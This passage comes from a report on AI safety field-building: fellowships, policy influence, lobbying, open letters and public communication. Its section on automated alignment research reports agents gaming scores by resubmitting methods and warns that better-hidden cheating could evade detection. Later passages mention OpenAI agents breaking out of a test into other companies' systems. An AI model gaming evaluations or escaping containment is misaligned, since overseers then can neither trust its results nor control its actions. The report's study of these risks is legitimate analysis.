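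MATS has ties to the AI companies. Anthropic runs the pitch session described above, and its staff mentor many MATS projects. But MATS can also offer mentors who don't work for a company that sells AI models, and fellows who fall out with one company still have the programme's support.

### What fellows study

In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg (2026) describes each project on a fellowship's list as a senior researcher's bet on what will matter. Garg had applied to many fellowships, then sorted the projects and streams of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by theme. These lists show what mentors offer, which may differ from what most fellows end up doing.

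Many MATS projects have been on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 52% of that cohort's presentations featured it. This was a large share for one approach when researchers hardly knew which approaches would work. MATS now has tracks for theory, forecasting, policy, computer security and biosecurity as well as experiments.

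Short, mentor-led programmes are worse at producing people with new ideas. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, written by someone at MATS about a rival fellowship, acknowledges this. It describes "Connectors", who link theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. Connectors need 12 to 24 months to develop, but MATS then offered ten weeks with an optional four-month extension, and chose fellows to fit its mentors' existing plans. The extension is now longer, which gives some fellows enough time, but to get in they still have to appeal to a mentor who already knows what he or she wants done.

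Critics also complain that mentors choose good programmers who have hardly thought about why AI might be dangerous. Defenders of MATS reply that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, and that someone can build an excellent research tool without worrying about extinction. The point about tools is true, but fellows may work for thirty years after the three-month programme, and MATS has no say over where, including whether they join capabilities teams. Their reasons for applying therefore matter more to MATS than they would to an employer.

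### The shortage of managers and generalists

Nearly all of these programmes train researchers, although organisations such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have found it harder to hire people who can run things.

The EA Forum post's grid of programmes has a column for generalists, but many of its entries are more specialised. The middle level includes programmes for journalists, communicators and student organisers, and several at the top level are incubators for people who want to start an organisation. People who want to manage a team of researchers at an existing organisation have few programmes to apply to.

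Research fellowships are easier to run than management training because they need a mentor and a problem, and they end with a paper the funder can read. Trainee managers need people to manage, and few organisations will give them a team for ten weeks. So it may be better to hire experienced managers from universities, hospitals or technology companies and send them on a course like BlueDot's. The new MATS track for founders and field-builders should also help, and MATS's research managers are learning a job that most of the field needs.

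Training more managers won't create the money to employ them. A commenter on *tilmanr's shortform* argues that the field has too few paid positions, and that people who can't find one after a training programme will probably lose their new skills or leave the field. This is a good reason not to expand a programme faster than its graduates find work. But a shortage of managers can also limit the number of paid positions, because a funder who wants to pay for twenty more researchers has to find someone who can run their organisation.

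### Whether AI will do the research

A more basic objection is that training people is a waste of time because AI may soon do this research itself. The main evidence comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which describes a study in which AI agents, working largely on their own, tried to train a strong model using only a weaker one as its supervisor. Anthropic says the agents outperformed human researchers on this problem.

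A second study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI can do a trainee researcher's work. They asked agents to fix ten common faults of language models, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Chen, who led the study, was a trainee researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

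For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, sharing their results as they went. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

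The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

*Share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)*

A method that raised a model's score from 40 to 70 out of 100 closed half the gap to 100. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results using a geometric mean. Because this multiplies the results together, a method that made no improvement on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

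The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. These methods also helped on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

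Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, AI agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The human figure is the average of six people's proposals, and the agents did only 20% better than the best of those. The conditions were also far from equal, because the agents could test an idea, see it fail and try again, while the people had to submit their proposals without running them. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably contributed.

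Even so, Chen and colleagues estimated that each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, excluding the processors, which is less than one person's pay for an eight-hour day. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea did not improve their results, which should worry anyone whose fellowship consists of trying out a mentor's idea.

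The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. The researchers caught the cheating partly by reading the agents' reasoning, and they warn that a model trying harder to hide its cheating might succeed.

The more important limit is that people had already identified all ten faults and built tests for them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research has no such test. Even honest agents could then produce a convincing case that a new AI system is safe, with a mistake that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. This would be worse than an obvious failure because people would use the system.

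*Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more hopeful about experiments, which resemble the ordinary science that people have long been able to check. It expects more trouble with conceptual questions, where the only way to check an answer may be to think hard about it. Automated experiments could still help by testing some of the ideas.

The objection is strong against training in which a fellow spends three months reducing a known fault on a public test, because agents can already do that work for a few hundred dollars. People are still needed to notice new faults, design tests for them, and find the mistake in a result that looks excellent. Researchers have usually learned to do this by running experiments themselves, so beginners are a poor first choice for supervising a hundred agents. A programme could let agents run the experiments and ask fellows to find what is wrong with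 them, while mentors check whether the fellows have missed anything.

The usual reply to the concern that AI will soon automate research is that some newcomers contribute within a year, before AI can take over the rest of the work. Most of Anthropic's earlier fellows had work to publish from a four-month programme, although not every paper is a useful contribution. 80,000 Hours titled one newsletter "Spend 2027 working on AI safety". That advice makes sense for an engineer who could start a fellowship in January, but is much less helpful to a first-year student who plans to take a doctorate and look for a job in 2034. If research may be automated soon, a founder should favour short programmes and people who already have most of the skills they need.

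## Preparing governments

A researcher who finds a dangerous fault in an AI model can publish the finding, but only a government can make the company fix the fault. Officials need to understand the problem to do this well, and few have the background. Research centres write reports for them, fellowships lend them experts, public institutes employ experts directly, and campaign groups brief legislators in person. Most of these organisations claim some influence, but their claims are much stronger evidence when an official confirms them.

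### Research centres

A research centre studies questions that officials will probably face later. Suppose a senator's aide has a week to decide whether the senator should back limits on selling computer chips to China. The aide has no time to do the research but can phone someone who finished it last year.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) does this work in Washington, and its initial funding was unusually large. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave it $55 million before its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an October 2023 Politico investigation. CSET told Politico that it alone decides what to research and recommend. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, later oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House,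 though his own career may have helped him get that job more than CSET's reports did.

GovAI began inside FHI, so its early costs are hard to separate from that institute's. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) describes its fellowships, in which students and mid-career professionals new to AI governance spend three months researching a question under a supervisor. Some of GovAI's influence has come through people who left it. Jade Leung, who helped found it, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and, in 2025, the prime minister's adviser on AI.

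A comment by Senator Mitt Romney is some independent evidence that lawmakers listen to such experts. In September 2023, CSET's executive director and Jeff Alstott of RAND, another think tank that Open Philanthropy has funded, testified to a Senate panel about AI's long-term dangers. Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". But Congress did not adopt licensing for advanced AI, which Alstott said he had proposed to about 40 congressional staff that spring.

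Other claims of influence are much weaker. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026) reports that its researchers briefed MPs on Britain's dependence on foreign AI, and that the next day a Commons committee published conclusions that "closely echo" theirs. The briefing is unlikely to have caused the resemblance, because committees finish their reports more than a day before publishing them. For example, MPs ordered the printing of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) eight days before it came out. The researchers may have reached the committee some other way, but a donor should ask how.

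### Fellows in government offices

A fellowship pays an expert's salary, so a legislator gets a specialist for nothing. American law has let nonprofits do this since 1970.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years. It trains them first and introduces them to earlier fellows. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group. The advertisement for the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* mentions more than 85 other fellows and alumni. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists 150 "fellows placed", but the Horizon review it quotes counts everyone helped into technology policy by any Horizon programme.

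Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written for donors, says that every fellow who completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. That is a strong record, although people who apply to work in Congress usually already want a career in policy.

TechCongress runs a similar fellowship. Its *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists an engineer who joined the Republican majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and a cryptographer from LinkedIn who went to work for the Democratic senator Ron Wyden. Placing people with both parties gives a programme some protection when power changes hands.

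It is easier to show that offices value fellows than that fellows change policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee told Politico that the committee had hired its Horizon fellow full-time. The fellow had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that subsidises chip factories and research. The hire confirms that people with no stake in Horizon found the fellow useful, but the aide didn't name any decision that the fellow had changed.

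### What Politico found

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators who led on AI for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal was proposing to make companies get a licence to build advanced AI.

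The investigation also traced Open Philanthropy's links to AI companies. The organisation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the organisation's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president.

The article used these facts to imply that fellows were pushing Congress towards speculative dangers and away from present harms such as bias and misinformation, and that the resulting rules would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Politico did not prove either claim. It did not identify a clause that a fellow had written, or a senator whose mind a fellow had changed. One senator's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and another said senior aides always supervised theirs.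 Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on licensing. OpenAI's chief executive had called for licences, but an Anthropic co-founder had publicly opposed them.

Lazzaro (2023), retelling the story in Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. "Covertly" is too strong, since Horizon listed the fellows' placements and the OpenAI fellow's previous job on its website, though its funding was harder to see.

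Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. He said Horizon was now independent, but did not answer when asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Speaking for Open Philanthropy, Mike Levine said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. He argued that strict rules would cost the richest AI companies most, which the critics disputed. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity.

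The most awkward evidence for both organisations was a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. It said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that candidates did not need any particular worldview. Even if Horizon never tested anyone's beliefs, the early advertising would have attracted people who agreed with the funder.

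### Who pays, who selects and what they disclose

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. This rule would stop most of Horizon's work in Congress and disrupt much older programmes. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run fellowships in Congress since 1973, and scientific societies choose and pay for many of the fellows. A society of physicists wants Congress to spend more on physics, so under Stretton's rule its fellow could not advise on research budgets.

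The older programmes have two advantages. First, they draw on many societies that want different things, while Horizon began with one funder that had a definite view. Second, when a physics society sponsors a fellow, colleagues can tell from the society's name whose interests to watch for. Someone who met a Horizon fellow in 2023 would have had to look up Horizon, and then Open Philanthropy, to learn the same thing.

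David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked only for full disclosure. This is the better standard, because Congress could keep the experts and take their backgrounds into account. A fellowship could meet it by publishing how much each funder gives and letting offices choose from all the fellows. Fellows could also tell their supervisors about the funder's investments and avoid bills that would affect those investments.

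Criticism of Horizon continued in November 2025, when the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated Stretton's objection and Horizon's 2023 answer, and added that Matheny had once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

Zwetsloot told Politico he hoped that governments would eventually employ enough experts of their own to make such fellowships unnecessary.

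### Staffing public institutes

In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into the body that became the AI Security Institute, which tests AI companies' models and advises ministers. The institute needed people who already understood advanced AI, and few such people worked outside AI companies and the AI safety field. Politico wrote that year that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI, but gave no count.

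The American equivalent of the British institute has a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

The best-documented case of influence by any of these organisations came on 30 November 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he attributes this view to conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies. Burnham had the institute publish its briefing letter to him. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement on keeping AI under human control.

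The institute still can't make a company do anything. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the findings of the Commons committee that wrote *Guardrails for growth*. The committee found that the institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and on finding talented staff. It wanted a separate regulator with legal power to pause dangerous training or block a release. It also thought that ministers should decide how much risk to accept, with the institute supplying the technical evidence. That division makes sense, because voters can't remove the institute's staff.

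### Briefing legislators directly

Staff at ControlAI, a London campaign group founded in 2023, email politicians they have never met to request a meeting. They explain that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction. They then ask the politician to sign a statement that calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI and describes superintelligence as a danger to national and global security. According to *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*, by one of the group's policy advisers, two staff led most of the early briefings. About a third of the politicians briefed were MPs, a similar share were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

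In February, Alfour reported in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and that 112 supported its campaign. By 5 May it had 125 supporters there. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, still gave "over 125" in August, so recruitment in Britain may have slowed. The group has grown faster abroad. Andrea Miotti counted 279 lawmakers briefed by March in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), and by August the total was more than 400 across Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, with more than 30 Canadian supporters.

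All these figures come from ControlAI. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives the figure of 125, without giving a source. A letter to Burnham in September is a better check, because the politicians named on it could object if ControlAI had misused their names. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers signed it, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

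The most detailed assessment comes from lgonza and a co-author, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026). Both belong to a community that works with ControlAI and that some of its staff helped to found, as they openly admit. They found that about half of the lawmakers who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. They rank ControlAI among the fastest and most economical campaigns in recent British politics. But its total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, while some of the campaigns they compare it with counted only MPs. Counting only MPs gives a less flattering result:

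| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 3 | About 3 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 7 | 3–5 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 3 | 1–2 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10 | 10–20 |

The other campaigns had an easier start, because MPs already knew about the EU and climate change. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament and was raising a subject that most members had never considered. Its team of three did well to get this far, although other campaigns have recruited MPs faster. The Big Ask also ended with a law, the Climate Change Act of 2008, which is a better result than signatures.

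ControlAI's campaign has started to produce proposed legislation. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, tabled an amendment in March 2026 that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* confirms that ControlAI drew up the bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explains that bills of this kind rarely pass, and the government has said it does not support this one. The bill defines superintelligence as AI capable of seriously damaging British security, a definition that might already cover a system that is good at hacking.

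### The political campaign against AI safety groups

The critics Politico quoted had mostly worried that Congress would neglect the harms AI already does. In 2025, people who wanted fewer rules of any kind took up the accusation that warnings about AI serve the companies that build it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X in October that Anthropic was using fear to get regulation that suited it, and blamed the company for a rush of state laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company wanted a single national standard and that the California law it had supported exempted smaller developers.

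Technology investors had already begun to spend on elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers argue that separate AI rules in each of the fifty states would slow American companies and help China. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards, so AI companies or their executives now fund both sides.

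While fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed groups that opposed its plans to restructure. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes how a man brought legal documents in August 2025 to the home of Tyler Johnston, the only employee of The Midas Project, a watchdog that had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups. They denied taking his money and called the subpoenas intimidation.

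A company sued by a billionaire may reasonably ask whom he is paying. But a subpoena is a heavy burden for an organisation with one employee, and OpenAI could have asked for evidence of Musk's money and little else. OpenAI has since won at trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026), but that doesn't settle whether the subpoenas were fair.

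Other accusations concern foreign influence. In a July letter, the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) urged the Justice Department to act against foreign interference in American debates about AI. The first evidence it cited was that Chinese and Russian state media had opposed American AI infrastructure. This may well be true, but it does not show that any American group took their money.

ControlAI attracted suspicion because it is British. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence, and RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) repeats a claim that the bill "was drafted in London". As evidence, the article quotes TIME, which reported that ControlAI wrote the British bill and consulted on the American one. Miotti says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group gave a draft to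 congressional offices in both parties. But the ban he describes would leave other AI development alone, while Sanders's bill would also pause advanced AI. ControlAI clearly had some influence on Sanders's bill, but probably didn't write it.

RedState also names Jaan Tallinn as a funder of ControlAI and an early investor in Anthropic. This is poor evidence of a commercial plot, since an Anthropic investor would probably lose money if governments banned the company's most ambitious product. Still, a group that writes bills should publish its accounts, and Longterm Wiki lists no major funders disclosed by ControlAI itself.

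Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the American bill and its House companion were still in committee when Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Congress should be more receptive to the bill's sponsors from January. But President Trump, who could veto it, has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

### Quiet expertise or open advocacy

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan, thinks most AI policy organisations have misunderstood their problem. He believes most politicians have never heard of superintelligence or the danger of extinction, so someone simply has to tell them. He says think tanks instead act as if politicians had heard the case and rejected it, and that they worry about looking respectable and talk about milder problems. According to Alfour, experts warned him that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction,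 and the experts were wrong.

He seems to be right. More than a hundred politicians from several parties signed a statement that mentions extinction in its first sentence, and many had known nothing about the subject a few weeks earlier. Funders can also have other reasons to be cautious. A commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA* cites the campaigner Holly Elmore's complaint that effective altruist funders avoid public campaigns for a pause because they don't want to lose influence with AI companies.

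The best reply to Alfour is that informing politicians is much easier than getting a government to act, and lgonza's own figures support this. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, British ministers held at least 530 meetings with AI companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI. A backbencher risks little by signing a statement, while a minister has to defend a law against companies that may move their investment elsewhere. Signatories also want different things. Luciana Berger, the peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Fortune that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities.

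Public campaigns can also provoke anger that nobody can control. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses a violent attack that people in AI safety condemned but some opponents of AI celebrated. It suggests that the field warned the public before building a broad coalition that could channel people's fear into ordinary politics.

Burnham's change of position partly supports each side. In September his government refused to back Sobel's bill. Less than three months later he was warning about AI that escapes human control, and he credited the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, which favours quiet expertise. But the September letter had asked him to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and he then announced that he would. By then OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company's systems, which probably did more to persuade him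 than any briefing.

A government needs advisers it trusts to report bad news accurately, and some pressure to act on what they say. One organisation will struggle to provide both, because a minister who has read its demands in a newspaper will wonder whether its evidence is selective. A founder with access to officials should therefore protect that access and leave campaigning to a separate group with its own money. A founder without access risks much less by emailing every member of Parliament.

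## Informing the public

Before 2023 MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, mostly talked to people who might do technical research. It thought the danger was a technical problem that most people could do little to solve. It also thought research offered more hope than a worldwide halt, which governments were very unlikely to agree to. Other people had reputations to protect. According to MIRI, many who knew about the risk said nothing or discussed it only with insiders, and several people advised its communications manager to build up credibility and avoid seeming weird. Foresight's trouble with gray goo suggests that this advice was reasonable.

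### Why MIRI went public

By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had lost hope in their main research programme. Then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, were better than some staff had expected, which suggested that less time was left.

The public's reaction was more encouraging. In March 2023 Yudkowsky argued in TIME for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year MIRI's chief executive attended a Senate forum on AI, where Chuck Schumer began by asking the guests how likely they thought doom was. MIRI decided to put policy and communication ahead of research. It still thought this was very unlikely to work, but more likely to work than anything else.

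MIRI now wants the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI everywhere. In the meantime it asks companies and governments to prepare an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical controls they would need to stop later. It expects political bargaining to reduce these requests to a useless compromise unless officials believe that the technology would kill them and their children. Its staff therefore tell officials directly that it would, and they tell voters too, because elected officials want to please voters. They leave protests to other groups. They also don't stage demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because they think the worst abilities will appear too late for a demonstration to help.

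Lisa Thiergart, a member of staff, disagreed publicly, expecting more from technical arguments aimed at regulators, government scientists and AI companies than from philosophical ones aimed at the public. A reader worried that if AI systems soon seemed to behave well, people would stop believing MIRI about anything. Others answered that people should trust MIRI less if it proved wrong. That answer is honest, but the public may not distinguish between MIRI and more cautious groups, which could also lose credibility.

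The change did not require a bigger budget. MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, near the bottom of its range for the previous five years. As part of this work, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a short book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training and so can't choose exactly what goals the systems will have. They expect that a system far more capable than people would pursue goals nobody intended, and that people could not stop it. They propose an international treaty to prevent anyone from building such a system.

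The book became a New York Times bestseller, but some of the people who bought it must have agreed with it already. Many more people will have seen only the title, which presents as certain something that many AI safety researchers regard as a possibility.

### Four open letters

Yudkowsky wrote his TIME article in response to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which he thought asked for too little. The letter was the first of four prominent letters about advanced AI between 2023 and 2026.

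| Letter | Request | Signers | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause Giant AI Experiments, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio and more than 31,000 others | No pause |
| Statement on AI risk, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and hundreds of scientists and public figures | British summit on AI safety in November |
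| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support | More than 50,000 people | Bills in Britain and the United States, neither of them law |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Have the US government support international work on ways to slow AI development | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies | The US Treasury Secretary rejected a pause |

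The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. It also asked that the pause be "public and verifiable" and that governments impose one if the labs didn't act quickly (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits.

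The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested judging a model's power by the amount of computation used to train it. FLI also thought that AI companies might secretly welcome a pause, because a pause that bound all of them would remove the pressure to keep up. Someone shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed it.

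The companies carried on developing AI after the pause letter, as MIT Technology Review (2023) noted six months later. The letter's defenders say it succeeded in another way. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), it helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. In *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, Marcus, who signed the letter, gives it some credit for the new attention to AI policy.

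FLI's letter may well have drawn governments' attention to AI, but GPT-4 came out in the same month, and governments would have paid more attention to AI in 2023 anyway. FLI mentions that, in the same week as the letter, an advocacy group asked American regulators to stop new GPT releases, but the group had probably begun preparing its request before it saw the letter. FLI has a better case with UNESCO, which, according to FLI, used the letter to press member governments to move faster on AI ethics.

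The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement is a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't require anyone to do anything, which is presumably why the heads of three competing companies could sign it. Unlike FLI's 2015 letter, it explicitly mentions extinction. The signatures showed that at least some serious AI scientists didn't consider the idea absurd.

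FLI's superintelligence statement asked for much more. Its supporters, whom the Center for AI Safety called a bipartisan coalition, ranged from the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Members of the public could sign too, so the total number of signatures measures enthusiasm more than expertise. Eleven months later, politicians in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence. The statement may have encouraged them, but ControlAI, which drew up the British bill, had begun briefing politicians before it appeared.

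### What the companies' employees signed

Pacing the Frontier (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its signers worked for the companies that would have to slow down. They included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative.

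The wording of the frontier lab employees' open letter made it easy to sign. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points out that it separates preparing to slow down from actually slowing down, uses "pace" rather than "pause", and leaves out the worst dangers. An employee who thinks it is much too early to slow down can still want the option. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a signer, thought the statement would help establish common knowledge. For example, an engineer at OpenAI might have worried for years without realising how many people at Google felt the same way.

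At least some of what followed the letter had other causes. A week before it appeared, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this incident had forced the company to pause its model training, so the pause can't be credited to the letter. Amodei himself later called for pacing frontier AI development, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, but he had already signed the letter, so it is unlikely to have changed his mind.

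An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) complained that none of the earlier letters had made any difference. That is true if success means companies slowed down. The US government's first response to the employees' letter was also discouraging. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by the Center for American Progress, said that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The employees had not asked for what he was rejecting. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the companies want neutral guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold all of them to the same rules. If that also worked between countries, Bessent would have less reason to worry about China.

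An organiser who wants a company to stop will not get most of its employees' signatures, and will probably also need a law.

### Video

A letter gets a few days of news coverage, while people may go on finding a good video for years. Videos are also easier to evaluate than policy work, because anyone can see how many people watched. In 2025 this led people who wanted a charity evaluator for AI safety to start with YouTube. They compared channels by how many minutes of viewing each dollar bought:

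*Viewer-minutes per dollar = views × length in minutes × share watched ÷ cost*

A 27-minute short film that won a $20,000 prize has 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, people spent about 4.6 million minutes watching. If the prize covered the film's cost, each dollar bought 228 minutes of viewing. Both assumptions are guesses. If the film-maker's time and expenses came to $60,000, each dollar bought 76 minutes.

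The evaluators then multiplied each channel's minutes by scores for the quality of its audience, how faithfully it conveys the argument, and how closely its message matches what they want people to hear. If the film scored 0.5 on all three, its 228 minutes would shrink to about 29, so the result depends heavily on scores people have to make up. Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, scored well partly because one of the evaluators asked about 50 people to name their favourite creator.

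Rational Animations spent more than all the other channels in the comparison combined and ranked eighth in minutes per dollar, with or without the scores.

The main objection to using minutes of viewing to rank channels is that viewing isn't valuable by itself. A channel that moves one engineer to change careers may do more good than one that entertains a million teenagers, but it would rank lower. Critics wanted to count what viewers did next. That is harder, but an organisation could start by asking all course and job applicants where they first heard about AI risk.

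Mox has proposed a fellowship in which twenty people would spend three months making videos about AI safety. To advertise it, Mox cites an average of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. Donors shouldn't expect the fellows to match that average at first, since established channels already have subscribers.

### Paying for journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which launched in 2022, pays early-career reporters to cover AI in a newsroom for several months. Time, Bloomberg, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times have hosted its fellows. Its funders include FLI and Coefficient Giving.

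In 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported on OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. FLI was one of the groups in the story. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the facts. NBC then quietly added a note about the connection.

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, answered that funders have no influence on what fellows write and that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". He thought it telling that OpenAI had attacked the funding instead of the findings. People at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company said that the outlets' own editors supervised the fellows. Tani accepts that fellows have produced real scoops, some critical of Anthropic and some positive about AI, but he thinks editors should hesitate before taking reporters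 paid by an outside group with a point of view. His outlet, Semafor, once took a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement within weeks, without publishing any of the fellow's work.

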